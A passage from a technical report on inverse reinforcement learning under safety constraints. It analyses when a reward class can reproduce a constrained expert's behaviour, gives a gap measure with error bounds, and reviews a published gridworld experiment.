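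The obstacle under regularisation comes from entropy in particular. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that a squared-norm regulariser, $f(\mu)=\tfrac12\lVert\mu\rVert_2^2$, is also strictly convex but can give an action zero probability. In the three-action example with this regulariser, an expert forbidden to take the shortcut always takes the long path. An unconstrained agent splits its choices equally between the two routes without a penalty, and matches the expert exactly once the penalty reaches 1. However, the model then treats some actions as impossible for the expert, so a single demonstration of such an action contradicts it.

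## Testing whether the reward class contains a suitable reward

With entropy regularisation and a soft constraint, an unconstrained learner can copy the expert by maximising the penalised reward. This helps only if the learner's reward class contains the penalised reward or another reward with the same optimal policy. Checking this requires a description of every reward with that optimal policy.

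### Which rewards make a given policy optimal

Theorem 4.5 in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour provides this description for any convex regulariser $f$. Under Slater's condition, a permitted occupancy measure $\mu$ is optimal for a reward $r$ if and only if

$$r\;\in\;\partial f(\mu)+\mathcal{U}+\mathcal{C}(\mu)+\mathcal{E}(\mu),$$

which means that $r$ is a sum of one element from each of the four sets.

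The set $\partial f(\mu)$ contains the gradient of the regulariser $f$, or its subgradients where $f$ is not differentiable. The gradient is the rate at which the regulariser grows as the agent spends more time on a state-action pair, and at an optimum the reward must balance that growth. For entropy regularisation, the gradient is $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$, plus a constant if there is only one state.

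The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the potential-shaping terms $\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(s')\mid s,a]$, one for each function $\eta$ of the state.

The set $\mathcal{C}(\mu)$ contains all non-negative linear combinations of the costs of the active constraints. Adding an element of this set to the reward makes unsafe actions more attractive, but the expert's policy stays optimal because it already incurs as much cost as each active constraint allows.

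The last set, $\mathcal{E}(\mu)$, contains changes that lower the reward of state-action pairs the policy never uses. Lowering the reward of an unused action gives the agent no reason to start using it. Under entropy regularisation this set contains only zero, because the optimal policy uses every action.

Corollary 4.7 applies the theorem to IRL. If the expert is realizable and the reward class is unrestricted, constrained IRL can return exactly the rewards in the sum above, with $\mu=\mu^E$. If the class is restricted to $\mathcal{R}$, it can return only those that also lie in $\mathcal{R}$. The expert is therefore realizable when $\mathcal{R}$ contains at least one reward from the sum.

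For a learner without the constraint, $\mathcal{C}$ drops out, and with entropy regularisation only $\beta\log\pi_E+\mathcal{U}$ remains, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this result. For any policy $\pi$ with positive probabilities and any function $v$ of the state, they show that exactly one reward makes $\pi$ optimal and gives the agent the value $v(s)$ from each state $s$ onwards:

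$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

To see why this reward works, suppose $v$ is the value function. Then taking $a$ in $s$ is worth $q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$, which equals $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. The softmax of $q(s,\cdot)$ at temperature $\beta$ is $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$. The best attainable value in $s$ is $\beta\log\sum_a\exp(q(s,a)/\beta)$, which equals $v(s)$ because the probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ sum to 1. So the potential in the shaping term is the learner's value function. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov et al., 2025) states the same result for continuous state spaces.

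Setting $v=0$ leaves the reward $\beta\log\pi_E$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) concludes from this that every policy with positive probabilities is optimal for some reward in this model. An unconstrained learner with an unrestricted reward class can therefore copy any such expert, whatever constraint the expert obeyed, so a reward class can lack a suitable reward only if it is restricted.

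For most policies, a restricted reward class contains no suitable reward. The gridworld in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's experiment has 36 states and 4 actions, so a reward consists of 144 numbers. Rewards that depend only on the state have 36 free numbers, and the potentials have another 36. Constant rewards belong to both groups, so together they cover at most 71 of the 144 dimensions. A policy picked at random would therefore almost certainly have no suitable state-only reward. The expert in that gridworld is an exception because its reward and safety costs depend only on the state, so its penalised reward does too.

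### The smallest gap

This description leads directly to a calculation. Let $r_w$ be the reward with weights $w$, and let $W$ be the set of weights that the class allows. The learner needs a reward of the form $\beta\log\pi_E$ plus shaping, so one looks for the weights and the potential that bring $r_w$ closest to that form:

$$\rho=\inf_{w\in W,\;\eta}\;\max_{s,a}\;\Bigl|\,r_w(s,a)-\beta\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\eta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\eta(s')\Bigr|.$$

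The expert's policy is realizable without the constraint exactly when some $w$ and $\eta$ give $\rho=0$. If $r_w$ is a weighted sum of features, we can test this with a linear program that minimises a number $t$ subject to every gap lying between $-t$ and $t$. The program stays linear if we also bound the sum of the absolute weights.

The procedure has three steps.

1. Estimate $\pi_E$ from the demonstrations. In a small problem, the share of visits to $s$ in which the expert took $a$ is enough. In a large one, a classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state can take its place.
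2. Solve for $w$ and $\eta$, using the learner's own $\beta$, $\gamma$ and dynamics.
3. If $\rho$ is zero up to estimation error, train the learner on $r_w$ and compare its policy with the expert's. If $\rho$ is clearly above zero, look at the state-action pairs with the largest gaps.

For a learner that has the constraint, the target also includes $k\Psi$ for each active constraint, and one minimises over $k\ge 0$ as well.

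The potential matters because a suitable reward can differ from the penalised reward. Suppose the shortcut in the running example led through a cell of its own, and rewards could depend only on the cell. A reward in the class could then penalise that cell, but not the decision one step earlier to take the shortcut. With $\gamma=0.9$, a penalty of 2.30 on the cell has the same effect as a penalty of 2.07 on the decision. The two rewards differ only by potential shaping, so the calculation treats them as equivalent.

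### Three reward classes for the same expert

The original example has only one state, so potential shaping can only add a constant. A suitable reward for the unconstrained learner must therefore equal the penalised reward plus a constant. The penalised reward is 0 for staying, $-0.07$ for the shortcut and 2 for the long path.

The simplest class has a single weight $w$ for reaching the goal, so its rewards are 0, $w$ and $w$. It always gives the shortcut and the long path the same reward, but a learner without the constraint needs them to differ by 2.07. The best choice of $w$ misses each path's target value by half this difference, so $\rho\approx 1.04$. The same class passes the test for a learner with the constraint. Adding $k=2.07$ times the safety cost to the target raises the shortcut's value from $-0.07$ to 2, and $w=2$ then fits all three actions.

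When the class contains no suitable reward, $\rho$ does not identify a single best reward. A constant shift can compensate for a change in $w$, so every $w$ between $-0.07$ and 2 has the same largest gap of 1.04, even though these values produce very different policies.

Adding a second weight $w_2$ that applies only to the shortcut changes the rewards to 0, $w_1+w_2$ and $w_1$. The weights $w_1=2$ and $w_2=-2.07$ then match the target exactly, so $\rho=0$. Two weights and a constant can match any three numbers, so this class would pass the test for any expert with positive probabilities. Passing is therefore not evidence that the expert values the goal or dislikes the shortcut.

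The third class has the same two features but requires $|w_1|+|w_2|\le 2$. The absolute values of the necessary weights sum to 4.07, so the class fails. The smallest gap is 0.52, reached at $w_1\approx 0.96$ and $w_2\approx -1.04$. The expert's own reward has weights 2 and 0, which exactly meet the bound, so a learner with the constraint can still use this class.

| Reward class | Rewards with the smallest gap (stay, shortcut, long path) | $\rho$ | Learner without the constraint | Learner with the constraint |
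|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight for the goal | 0, 0.96, 0.96 (one of many) | 1.04 | fails | passes |
| Second weight for the shortcut | 0, −0.07, 2 | 0 | passes | passes |
| Same two weights, absolute sum at most 2 | 0, −0.07, 0.96 | 0.52 | fails | passes |

Relaxing the bound by 1 lowers $\rho$ by 0.25, until $\rho$ reaches zero at a bound of 4.07. If the sum had to stay strictly below 4.07, the gap could be made arbitrarily small but never zero, so the expert would not be realizable. The definition therefore requires that some weights attain the minimum, although an arbitrarily small gap is harmless in practice.

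A bound on the weights is also meaningful only relative to the entropy weight $\beta$. The target is $\beta\log\pi_E$, so a learner with $\beta=0.4$ needs the weights 0.8 and $-0.83$. Their absolute values sum to 1.63, which is within the same bound of 2, so this learner can copy the expert exactly. Without a bound on the weights, $\beta$ rescales $\rho$ but cannot change whether $\rho$ is zero.

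### What the calculation requires

The shaping terms depend on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so both must be known or well estimated. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, report that none of the three standard models of an expert is robust to an error in either. They note that people often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. Their result is about inferring the right reward, but wrong transition probabilities also make the program here search the wrong set of shaping terms. It may then reject a class that contains a suitable reward or accept one that doesn't.

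The calculation also needs good estimates of the probabilities of rare actions, and unsafe actions are often rare under a safety constraint. The error in an action's estimated log-probability depends on how often the action occurs in the data. With 100 recorded decisions in the running example, the shortcut's log-probability has a standard error of about 0.3. For the first reward class, this gives an estimated $\rho$ of 1.04 with a standard error of about 0.17, so the failure is clear. If the expert took the shortcut only once in a thousand decisions, 100 recorded decisions would usually not include it.

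Averaging the squared gaps instead of taking the largest would make the calculation less sensitive to rare actions. But if the average were weighted by how often the expert visits each state-action pair, it would hide the unsafe actions and so be a poor measure of how badly a class fails. Belomestny and colleagues use this weighting in a least-squares method for selecting one reward from all those compatible with the expert, and it is sensible for that purpose. Suppose the limit on the shortcut falls from 10% to 0.1%. For the class with one weight, the largest gap rises from 1.04 to 3.39 because the missing penalty is larger, while the weighted root-mean-square gap falls from 0.62 to 0.21 because the expert hardly ever takes the shortcut.

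### Zeros and unvisited states

If the estimated probability of an action is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity and no finite reward fits the estimate. Concluding that no finite reward fits the expert is correct if the expert is under a hard ban, but wrong if the expert takes the action occasionally and the demonstrations happen to miss it.

Both obvious ways to handle an action that never appears in the data can make the test unreliable. Adding a small artificial count to every action makes $\rho$ depend mainly on the size of that count, which is arbitrary. If the shortcut never appears in 1,000 decisions, adding half a count gives it a log-probability of $-7.6$, while adding a hundredth of a count gives $-11.5$. Leaving the unseen action out of the comparison can let an unsuitable class pass. In the example, the expert has a 12% chance of never taking the shortcut in 20 decisions. If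 the shortcut is then left out, the class with one weight fits the other two actions perfectly at about $w=2$ and passes, but a learner trained on that reward takes the shortcut 46.8% of the time.

A deterministic expert assigns zero probability to every action but one in each state. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the characterisation of compatible rewards to other strongly convex regularisers, but excludes deterministic experts and epsilon-greedy experts, which usually take the best action and otherwise act at random. Both kinds of expert reveal which action is best but not by how much. Only the deterministic expert is a problem if the goal is to copy behaviour. An epsilon-greedy policy gives every action a positive probability, so some reward makes it optimal for the learner, even though the expert did not choose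 it by maximising that reward plus entropy.

States that never appear in the demonstrations cause a similar difficulty. The expert's action probabilities are arbitrary there, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour set them equal by convention. If the comparison includes these states, the class has to match a policy that nobody observed, so a suitable class may fail the test.

Dropping states is harmless if the agent cannot reach them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that demonstrations do not determine the reward wherever the expert goes with probability zero. An expert who gives every action positive probability eventually visits every state that any policy can reach, so a learner with the same starting states will not enter any state that the expert never visits.

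Dropping states that are reachable but missing from the data is more dangerous. Suppose the shortcut leads through its own cell and the recordings stop whenever the agent enters that cell. The cell's potential is then unrestricted, and setting it to $-2.30$ makes up for the whole missing penalty. The class with one weight therefore gets $\rho=0$ even though none of its rewards discourages the shortcut. Training the learner, as in step 3, would reveal the error, because the potential is supposed to be the learner's value function and the cell's value under this class's rewards is not $-2.30$.

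### Why a class fails in practice

A reward class usually lacks a suitable reward for one of two reasons, both of which appear in the example. In the first class, no feature marks the unsafe action, and in the third, a bound rules out the necessary penalty. Removing the bound and solving again distinguishes the two causes. If $\rho$ falls to zero, the bound was the cause. Otherwise, the class needs more features.

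Someone who knows the safety cost can check for missing features before collecting demonstrations. This check applies when the reward class consists of all weighted sums of some features and contains the expert's reward. The class then also contains a suitable reward for the unconstrained learner exactly when the features can express the safety cost up to potential shaping. With several active constraints, the features must express the sum of the costs, each weighted by its multiplier.

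Designers sometimes have good reasons to leave such features out. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that constrained IRL recovers the expert's true reward under a rank condition, which requires that no nonzero combination of the features is also a combination of shaping terms and safety costs. The same condition prevents an unconstrained learner from succeeding. A suitable reward would differ from the expert's by a shaping term minus the weighted costs, and the condition forces that difference to be zero. The expert's own reward would then have to produce the expert's policy without the constraint, which is impossible if the constraint affects the expert's behaviour.

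Their gridworld experiment uses one reward class of each kind. The smaller class has one feature for each of the 20 boundary cells and satisfies the rank condition, so it cannot work without the constraints. The larger class has a feature for every cell and can express the penalty. When IRL learned without the constraints, the larger class had about a tenth of the smaller class's occupancy error, measured with the constraints restored. When IRL learned with the constraints, the smaller class recovered the reward almost perfectly. The smaller class is therefore the better choice only when the learner knows the constraints.

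Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour need a bound on the weights to prove how many demonstrations are enough. In their experiment, bounding the sum of absolute weights also brought the learned reward closer to the expert's. They attribute this to sparsity, since such a bound favours rewards that are zero in most cells. But a penalty on unsafe cells requires additional non-zero weights.

A regulariser on the weights has a similar effect, even when the class passes the test. Suppose the learner in the running example has both features and no bound, but the training objective subtracts 0.05 for each unit of absolute weight. The optimal weights are then closer to zero than 2 and $-2.07$, and the learner takes the shortcut 15% of the time instead of 10%. Calculating $\rho$ would not reveal this because the calculation does not include the regulariser.

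When Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found a large policy error without constraints, the features were sufficient because there was one for every cell, but the bounds on the reward were tight. The expert's reward is 0.5 in two cells and 0 elsewhere, so its absolute values sum to 1 and its Euclidean norm is $1/\sqrt2$, exactly the limits of the two reward classes in the experiment. Under the first limit, adding any penalty on the constrained cells exceeds the bound, and shifting all rewards by a constant cannot help as long as most cells have neither a reward nor a penalty. Under the second, a constant shift lowers the norm enough to allow a very small penalty. Non-realizability is therefore a plausible explanation for the error, as they expected, and the norm bound is its most likely source.

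## How large the error is when the expert is not realizable

IRL returns a reward even when the reward class contains no suitable one, and a learner can still train a policy on it. More demonstrations bring this policy closer to the expert's, but only as far as the reward class allows. The size of the remaining error and its effect on safety depend on which rewards the class is missing.

### Error from too few demonstrations

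Theorem 5.1 in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour covers the favourable case, in which the learner has the safety constraint and the expert is realizable. The rewards are weighted sums of $d$ features, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. Let $R$ be the largest absolute value of any feature, $\varepsilon$ the error one is willing to accept, and $\delta$ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The theorem asks for $N$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, where

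$$N=\left\lceil\frac{32R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}\right\rceil,\qquad T=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(\varepsilon/8R)}{\ln\gamma}\right\rceil.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner then earns at most $\varepsilon$ less than the expert under the expert's own reward, including the entropy bonus. With entropy weight $\beta$, the policy error is also at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\beta}$. Policy error is the absolute difference between the two policies' action probabilities, summed over actions and averaged over the states the expert visits, so it lies between 0 and 2.

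A grid with 36 cells and one feature per cell has $R=1$ and $d=36$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound requires about 23,300 trajectories of 42 steps. At $\beta=1$, this guarantees a policy error of at most 0.45. Halving that limit takes 16 times as many trajectories, because $N$ grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ while the policy error shrinks only with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 9.3 million trajectories of 71 steps. These are worst-case numbers, and a real problem may need far fewer trajectories.

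The demonstrations enter the min-max problem only through the expert's average features. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded observations strays from its mean, keeps the estimated objective within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true one for every reward in the class at once. The proof uses realizability in the next step, where a realizable expert's policy and reward form a saddle point of the true objective. Together with the $\varepsilon/2$ bound, this implies that the expert falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best permitted behaviour under the learned reward.

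The remaining steps turn this shortfall into a policy error. Without a constraint, a policy's shortfall under an entropy-regularised reward is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from that policy to the optimal one, averaged over the states that the policy visits. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence at each state is at least half the square of the summed absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. The appendix prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the next line applies it correctly.

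The appendix also states the shortfall formula as an equality for constrained problems, where it holds only as an inequality. In the running example, an agent that always takes the long path earns 2, which is 0.44 less than the expert. The KL divergence accounts for 0.23 of this. The other 0.21 is the multiplier, 2.07, times the 10% shortcut allowance that the agent leaves unused. The theorem still holds because its proof requires only that the shortfall be at least as large as the KL term.

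### Error that more demonstrations cannot remove

Only the saddle-point step uses realizability. The following extension is original to this report, though it uses nothing beyond the steps above. For an unconstrained learner, let $\pi_w$ be the optimal policy for the reward with weights $w$, and let

$$S(w)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_E}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_w(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

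be the expert's shortfall under that reward. The notation $s\sim\pi_E$ means that states count in proportion to the discounted time the expert spends in them. Call the smallest shortfall in the class $S_{\min}$. With the same $N$ and $T$ as before, the demonstrations still distort the objective by at most $\varepsilon/2$, so the learned weights have a shortfall of at most $S_{\min}+\varepsilon$. Pinsker's inequality then gives

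$$\text{policy error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,(S_{\min}+\varepsilon)}{\beta}}.$$

Enough demonstrations make $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small but do not change $S_{\min}$. If $S_{\min}$ is positive, every policy the class can produce differs from the expert's in some state the expert visits, so the policy error itself cannot go to zero.

In the running example, suppose the reward class has a single weight for reaching the goal. The smallest shortfall is 0.31, at a weight of 1.43. At that weight, the learner stays 10.7% of the time, as the expert does, and takes each route 44.6% of the time. The expert takes one route 10% of the time and the other 79.3%, so the policy error is 0.69. The formula above gives an upper bound of 0.78.

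Swapping the minimum and the maximum in the IRL problem explains this result. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the learner's policy also solves a matching problem, which favours high entropy and average features close to the expert's. When the weights are unbounded, the features must match exactly, and the learner's policy is the one with the highest entropy among those that match. The goal weight fixes how often the learner reaches the goal, at 89.3% of the time, but not which route it takes. The learner uses both routes equally because that maximizes entropy.

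The learner's total under the expert's true reward, including the entropy bonus, is 2.745, while the expert's is 2.439. The learner scores higher because it ignores the limit on the shortcut, which the totals don't show. A guarantee that the learner scores nearly as high as the expert is therefore of little use for safety unless the learner also has the constraint, as it does in Theorem 5.1.

In a real problem nobody knows $S_{\min}$ in advance, but one can detect a floor in the policy error by training on increasing amounts of data. If the policy error levels off well above zero while the estimates of the expert's average features keep improving, more demonstrations are unlikely to help.

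### A bound from the smallest gap

The previous section used $\rho$ to measure how badly a reward class fails, where $\rho$ is the smallest achievable maximum gap between a reward in the class and one that makes the expert optimal. It also bounds the policy error. The derivation, again original to this report, combines standard facts.

1. Take the weights with the smallest gap. Their reward differs by at most $\rho$, in every state-action pair, from a reward for which the expert is optimal. Over a discounted future these differences add up, so the values of actions under the two rewards differ by at most $\rho/(1-\gamma)$.
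2. If no action's value changes by more than $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the old and the new softmax policy is at most $\Delta^2/(2\beta^2)$ in each state.
3. For these weights, the average KL divergence is therefore at most $\rho^2/(2\beta^2(1-\gamma)^2)$. IRL with exact knowledge of the expert chooses the weights with the smallest average KL divergence, so its result is at least as good.
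4. Pinsker's inequality turns this into

$$\text{policy error}\;\le\;\frac{\rho}{\beta\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

The running example has only one decision, so the factor $1-\gamma$ drops out. For the class with one goal weight, $\rho$ is 1.04 and the actual error is 0.69.

The bound weakens quickly as the horizon grows. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$ it is $10\rho$, which guarantees nothing once $\rho$ reaches 0.2 because the policy error never exceeds 2. The learner is close to the expert when $\rho$ is small, and may still be close when $\rho$ is large.

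Suppose an expert takes a dangerous action once in a million decisions, but a bound on the weights keeps the learner from taking it less than once in a thousand. With two actions and $\beta=1$, $\rho$ is about 3.5, while the policy error is only 0.002. The learner takes the dangerous action a thousand times as often as the expert, but this barely affects the policy error, so $\rho$ is the better warning for rare and severe accidents.

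### Similar error terms in other work

Other studies of IRL with a wrong model have the same two-part structure, although their errors have a different origin. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner whose discount factor $\hat\gamma$ is smaller than the expert's $\gamma_0$. Their bound on the lost value has one term that shrinks with the number of demonstrated decisions and another equal to

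$$\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max},$$

which does not depend on the data. With $\gamma_0=0.9$ and $\hat\gamma=0.8$, this term is 5 times the largest possible reward per step, or half of the most that any policy could collect.

They nevertheless recommend a discount factor below the true one when demonstrations are scarce, because a shorter horizon leaves fewer policies to choose from, which reduces overfitting. Bounding the reward weights involves a similar trade-off. If the absolute weights in Theorem 5.1 may sum to $c$ instead of 1, the required number of demonstrations grows with $c^2$. The running example needs a bound of 4.07 to accommodate the penalty on the shortcut. Raising the bound from 2 to 4.07 requires about four times as many demonstrations for the same $\varepsilon$, but it removes the error floor.

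Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to this problem. They choose the dynamics in which an expert demonstrates a task, so that the learned reward also works under other dynamics. An appendix covers experts who optimise a slightly different reward from the true one, or whose actions are more random or less random than the learner assumes. In these cases, the loss has an extra term equal to the expert's suboptimality under the true reward, and they write that "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

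When the learner gets the expert's randomness wrong, this bias grows at most with the square of the mismatch. The floor $S_{\min}$ behaves similarly, since it is at most $\rho^2/(2\beta(1-\gamma)^2)$. Halving a small mismatch therefore cuts either bound to a quarter of its value.

Villin and colleagues' result does not cover a typical expert with a safety constraint. It assumes that a single reward in the class explains the expert under all the dynamics, but the penalty that replaces a constraint generally changes with the dynamics. It also requires that reward to be very close to the true one. In the running example with a goal weight and a shortcut weight, the weights of the two rewards can be at most 0.35 apart, but the penalty on the shortcut is 2.07. In Villin and colleagues' experimental setting, with trajectories of 100 steps, the weights can be at most about five millionths apart.

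*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives no comparable bound because it only classifies rewards as equivalent or not, so it cannot distinguish small errors from large ones. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study policy-class error, which adds to the errors here and has its own bounds.

### From policy error to safety cost

A learner's policy error limits how much more safety cost it can incur than the expert. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total discounted cost that the learner expects after taking $a$ in $s$. By the performance difference lemma, a standard identity in reinforcement learning, the learner's total discounted cost exceeds the expert's by

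$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_E}\Bigl[\sum_a\bigl(\hat\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_E(a\mid s)\bigr)\,Q(s,a)\Bigr],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learner's policy. If the cost per step lies between 0 and $C_{\max}$, then $Q$ lies between 0 and $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The differences in probability sum to zero in each state, so the inner sum is at most half their absolute total times the range of $Q$. This gives

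$$\text{extra discounted cost}\;\le\;\frac{C_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\times\text{policy error}.$$

The threshold $b$ in the CMDP applies to the cost multiplied by $1-\gamma$. On that scale the factor is $C_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$.

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because the learner makes many decisions, and the other because the consequences of a bad decision can last. Suppose an agent starts in a safe area, and at each step a wrong turn would take it into an unsafe area that it cannot leave, where it incurs a cost of 1 at every step. The expert practically never takes the wrong turn, while the learner takes it 1% of the time. The policy error is only 0.02, but with $\gamma=0.9$ the learner spends 8.3% of its discounted time in the unsafe area, close to the 10% that the bound allows. If the threshold is 2%, this is more than four times the permitted amount.

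For many problems the bound is too loose to certify safety. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $C_{\max}=1$, with a policy error of only 0.02, the bound does not rule out a learner that is unsafe all the time.

The result is much stronger when the reward features can express the safety cost. At the optimum of the min-max problem, if the weights are unbounded, the learner's average features equal the expert's. Any cost that is a weighted sum of the features therefore has the same expected value for both, whether or not the expert is realizable. Potential shaping does not affect this, because a shaping term has the same average under every policy with the same starting states. With finitely many demonstrations, the learner's expected cost equals the expert's cost as estimated from those demonstrations.

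### Four reward classes in the running example

The table below shows what an unconstrained learner does in the three-action example when it knows the expert's policy exactly. The table covers the classes from the previous section and adds a class with a single weight that applies only to the shortcut. The last column shows the result of re-optimising each learned reward with the 10% limit restored, which matters for the gridworld experiment.

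| Weights in the reward class | Stay | Shortcut | Long path | Policy error | Policy error with the limit restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10.7% | 44.6% | 44.6% | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Shortcut | 45.0% | 10.0% | 45.0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goal and shortcut, absolute sum at most 2 | 21.6% | 20.8% | 57.6% | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Goal and shortcut, unbounded | 10.7% | 10.0% | 79.3% | 0 | 0 |

The classes with a single weight have almost the same policy error but very different safety costs. With only a goal weight, the learner reaches the goal as often as the expert but takes the shortcut more than four times as often. Its extra safety cost is 0.346, exactly half its policy error, which is the most the cost bound allows. With only a shortcut weight, feature matching makes the learner take the shortcut 10% of the time, as the expert does. Its errors affect only the task, because it stays where it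 is 45% of the time. When safety is the main concern, it therefore makes sense to add features that mark unsafe behaviour before refining those that describe the goal.

When the learner has both weights but their absolute sum is bounded by 2, the policy error is lower. The learner reaches the goal 78.4% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the expert, and takes the shortcut 20.8% of the time, compared with 10%. Both shortfalls are 10.8 percentage points. In the matching problem, a bound on the sum of absolute weights acts as a finite penalty on the largest mismatch in any feature. The learner therefore accepts some mismatch in exchange for more entropy, and this mismatch is equal in size across the features with nonzero weights. A bound that is too tight makes behaviour more random in general, as well as less cautious.

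### The gridworld experiment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their theory on the 36-cell grid from the previous section. Each move reaches the intended cell with 90% probability and otherwise ends in a random neighbouring cell. The expert receives a reward of 0.5 in each of two cells and nothing elsewhere, and the entropy weight is 1. Two rectangular regions have a safety cost of 1 per step. Each region has its own constraint, which limits the expert to at most 2% of its discounted time there.

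In the first part of the experiment, IRL received the expert's exact occupancy measure. The rewards came from the two classes described in the previous section, here called $\mathcal{R}_1$ (one weight per boundary cell) and $\mathcal{R}_2$ (one weight per cell), both with unbounded weights. For each class, IRL ran once with the constraints and once without them. The learned reward was then optimised again, first under the original limits and then without them. Each result was compared with the result of optimising the expert's true reward under the same limits.

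They report the summed absolute difference in occupancy, $\Delta\mu$, and the loss $\Delta J$ under the true reward, entropy bonus included.

| Reward class | Constraints during IRL | $\Delta\mu$, original limits | $\Delta J$, original limits | $\Delta\mu$, limits lifted | $\Delta J$, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{R}_1$ (boundary cells) | yes | $9.6\times10^{-9}$ | $5.3\times10^{-15}$ | $1.3\times10^{-7}$ | $9.2\times10^{-14}$ |
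| $\mathcal{R}_2$ (all cells) | yes | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ | $2.1\times10^{-10}$ | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| $\mathcal{R}_1$ (boundary cells) | no | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| $\mathcal{R}_2$ (all cells) | no | 0.0093 | 0.010 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

With the constraints, both classes reproduce the expert almost perfectly under the original limits. Without them, $\mathcal{R}_1$ has an occupancy error of 0.095, so the agent spends nearly 5% of its discounted time in the wrong state or on the wrong action. The expert is certainly not realizable in this case, because $\mathcal{R}_1$ satisfies the rank condition, which rules out any suitable reward for a learner without the constraints.

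The error of 0.0093 for $\mathcal{R}_2$ is harder to explain. This class contains the penalised reward, so unconstrained IRL should recover a reward that makes the expert optimal. The expert already obeys the limits, so restoring them should change nothing, and in theory the error is zero. Stopping the optimisation slightly too early could produce the error, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not discuss it.

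When the constraints are removed, the expert's true reward leads to different behaviour, and a reward with a penalty no longer fits. $\mathcal{R}_2$ comes closer to the expert than $\mathcal{R}_1$ under the original constraints if IRL ignores them, but it does worse once they are removed.

In the columns for the original limits, the learner's policy comes from optimising the learned reward with the limits restored, even when IRL ignored the constraints. A small error in these columns therefore means that the learned reward works well together with the constraint. With the limits lifted, the last two rows describe the unconstrained learner's own policy, but they compare it with an expert who is also free of the limits. The table therefore never compares an unconstrained learner's own policy with the one the expert demonstrated. In the running example with only a goal weight, restoring the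 limit reduces the learner's policy error from 0.69 to 0.13. It also reverses the order of two classes, since the class with the bounded weights has the smaller error without the limit and the larger error with it.

### Learning from demonstrations in the gridworld

The second part of the experiment compares each learner's policy with the one the expert demonstrated. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran IRL on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations of 10,000 steps each, and repeated every run with 10 independent sets of demonstrations. Rewards had one weight per cell, as in $\mathcal{R}_2$, but the weights were bounded. In one class, the absolute values of the weights summed to at most 1, and in the other, the Euclidean norm of the weights was at most $1/\sqrt2$.

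With the constraints, the policy error fell towards zero as the number of demonstrations grew, as Theorem 5.1 predicts. Without them, it stayed "quite large", which the authors "expect" to result from non-realizability, though they did not test this. The size of the bound depended less on the constraints than on the recovered rewards, which always lay on the boundary of the class. The authors chose $1/\sqrt2$ for that reason.

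The error is probably large because the norm bounds leave almost no room for a penalty, as explained in the previous section. The unconstrained learner's reward lay on the boundary, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the constrained learner's reward lay there too. Lack of data cannot be the reason, because the constrained learner succeeded with the same demonstrations.

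A direct test would repeat the unconstrained runs with a larger bound and change nothing else. Once the bound admits the penalised reward, the policy error should fall towards zero as demonstrations accumulate. If it stayed high, something other than the bound, such as the optimisation, would have to be the cause. The test would take little effort because the code is public.

Even a confirmed floor would be hard to compare with the bounds above. The experiment measures policy error as the unweighted sum of absolute differences over all cells and actions, which can reach 72 on this grid. A cell that the expert almost never enters counts as much as one where it spends half its time. Theorem 5.1 instead weights each cell by the expert's time there, and cells that the expert rarely visits have little influence on IRL. The expert spends at most 2% of its time in each constrained region, so part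 of the large error may come from those regions. The paper does not report how much time the unconstrained learner spends in them, which would also be needed to judge safety.

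## When the learner's policies cannot express the expert's behaviour

In the examples so far, the learner could have carried out the expert's policy if given the right reward. Some experts rely on something the learner lacks, such as memory of earlier events, a sense of touch or permission to enter a room. The learner's policy class cannot represent these experts' policies, and a richer reward class will not help.

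### A limit on every episode

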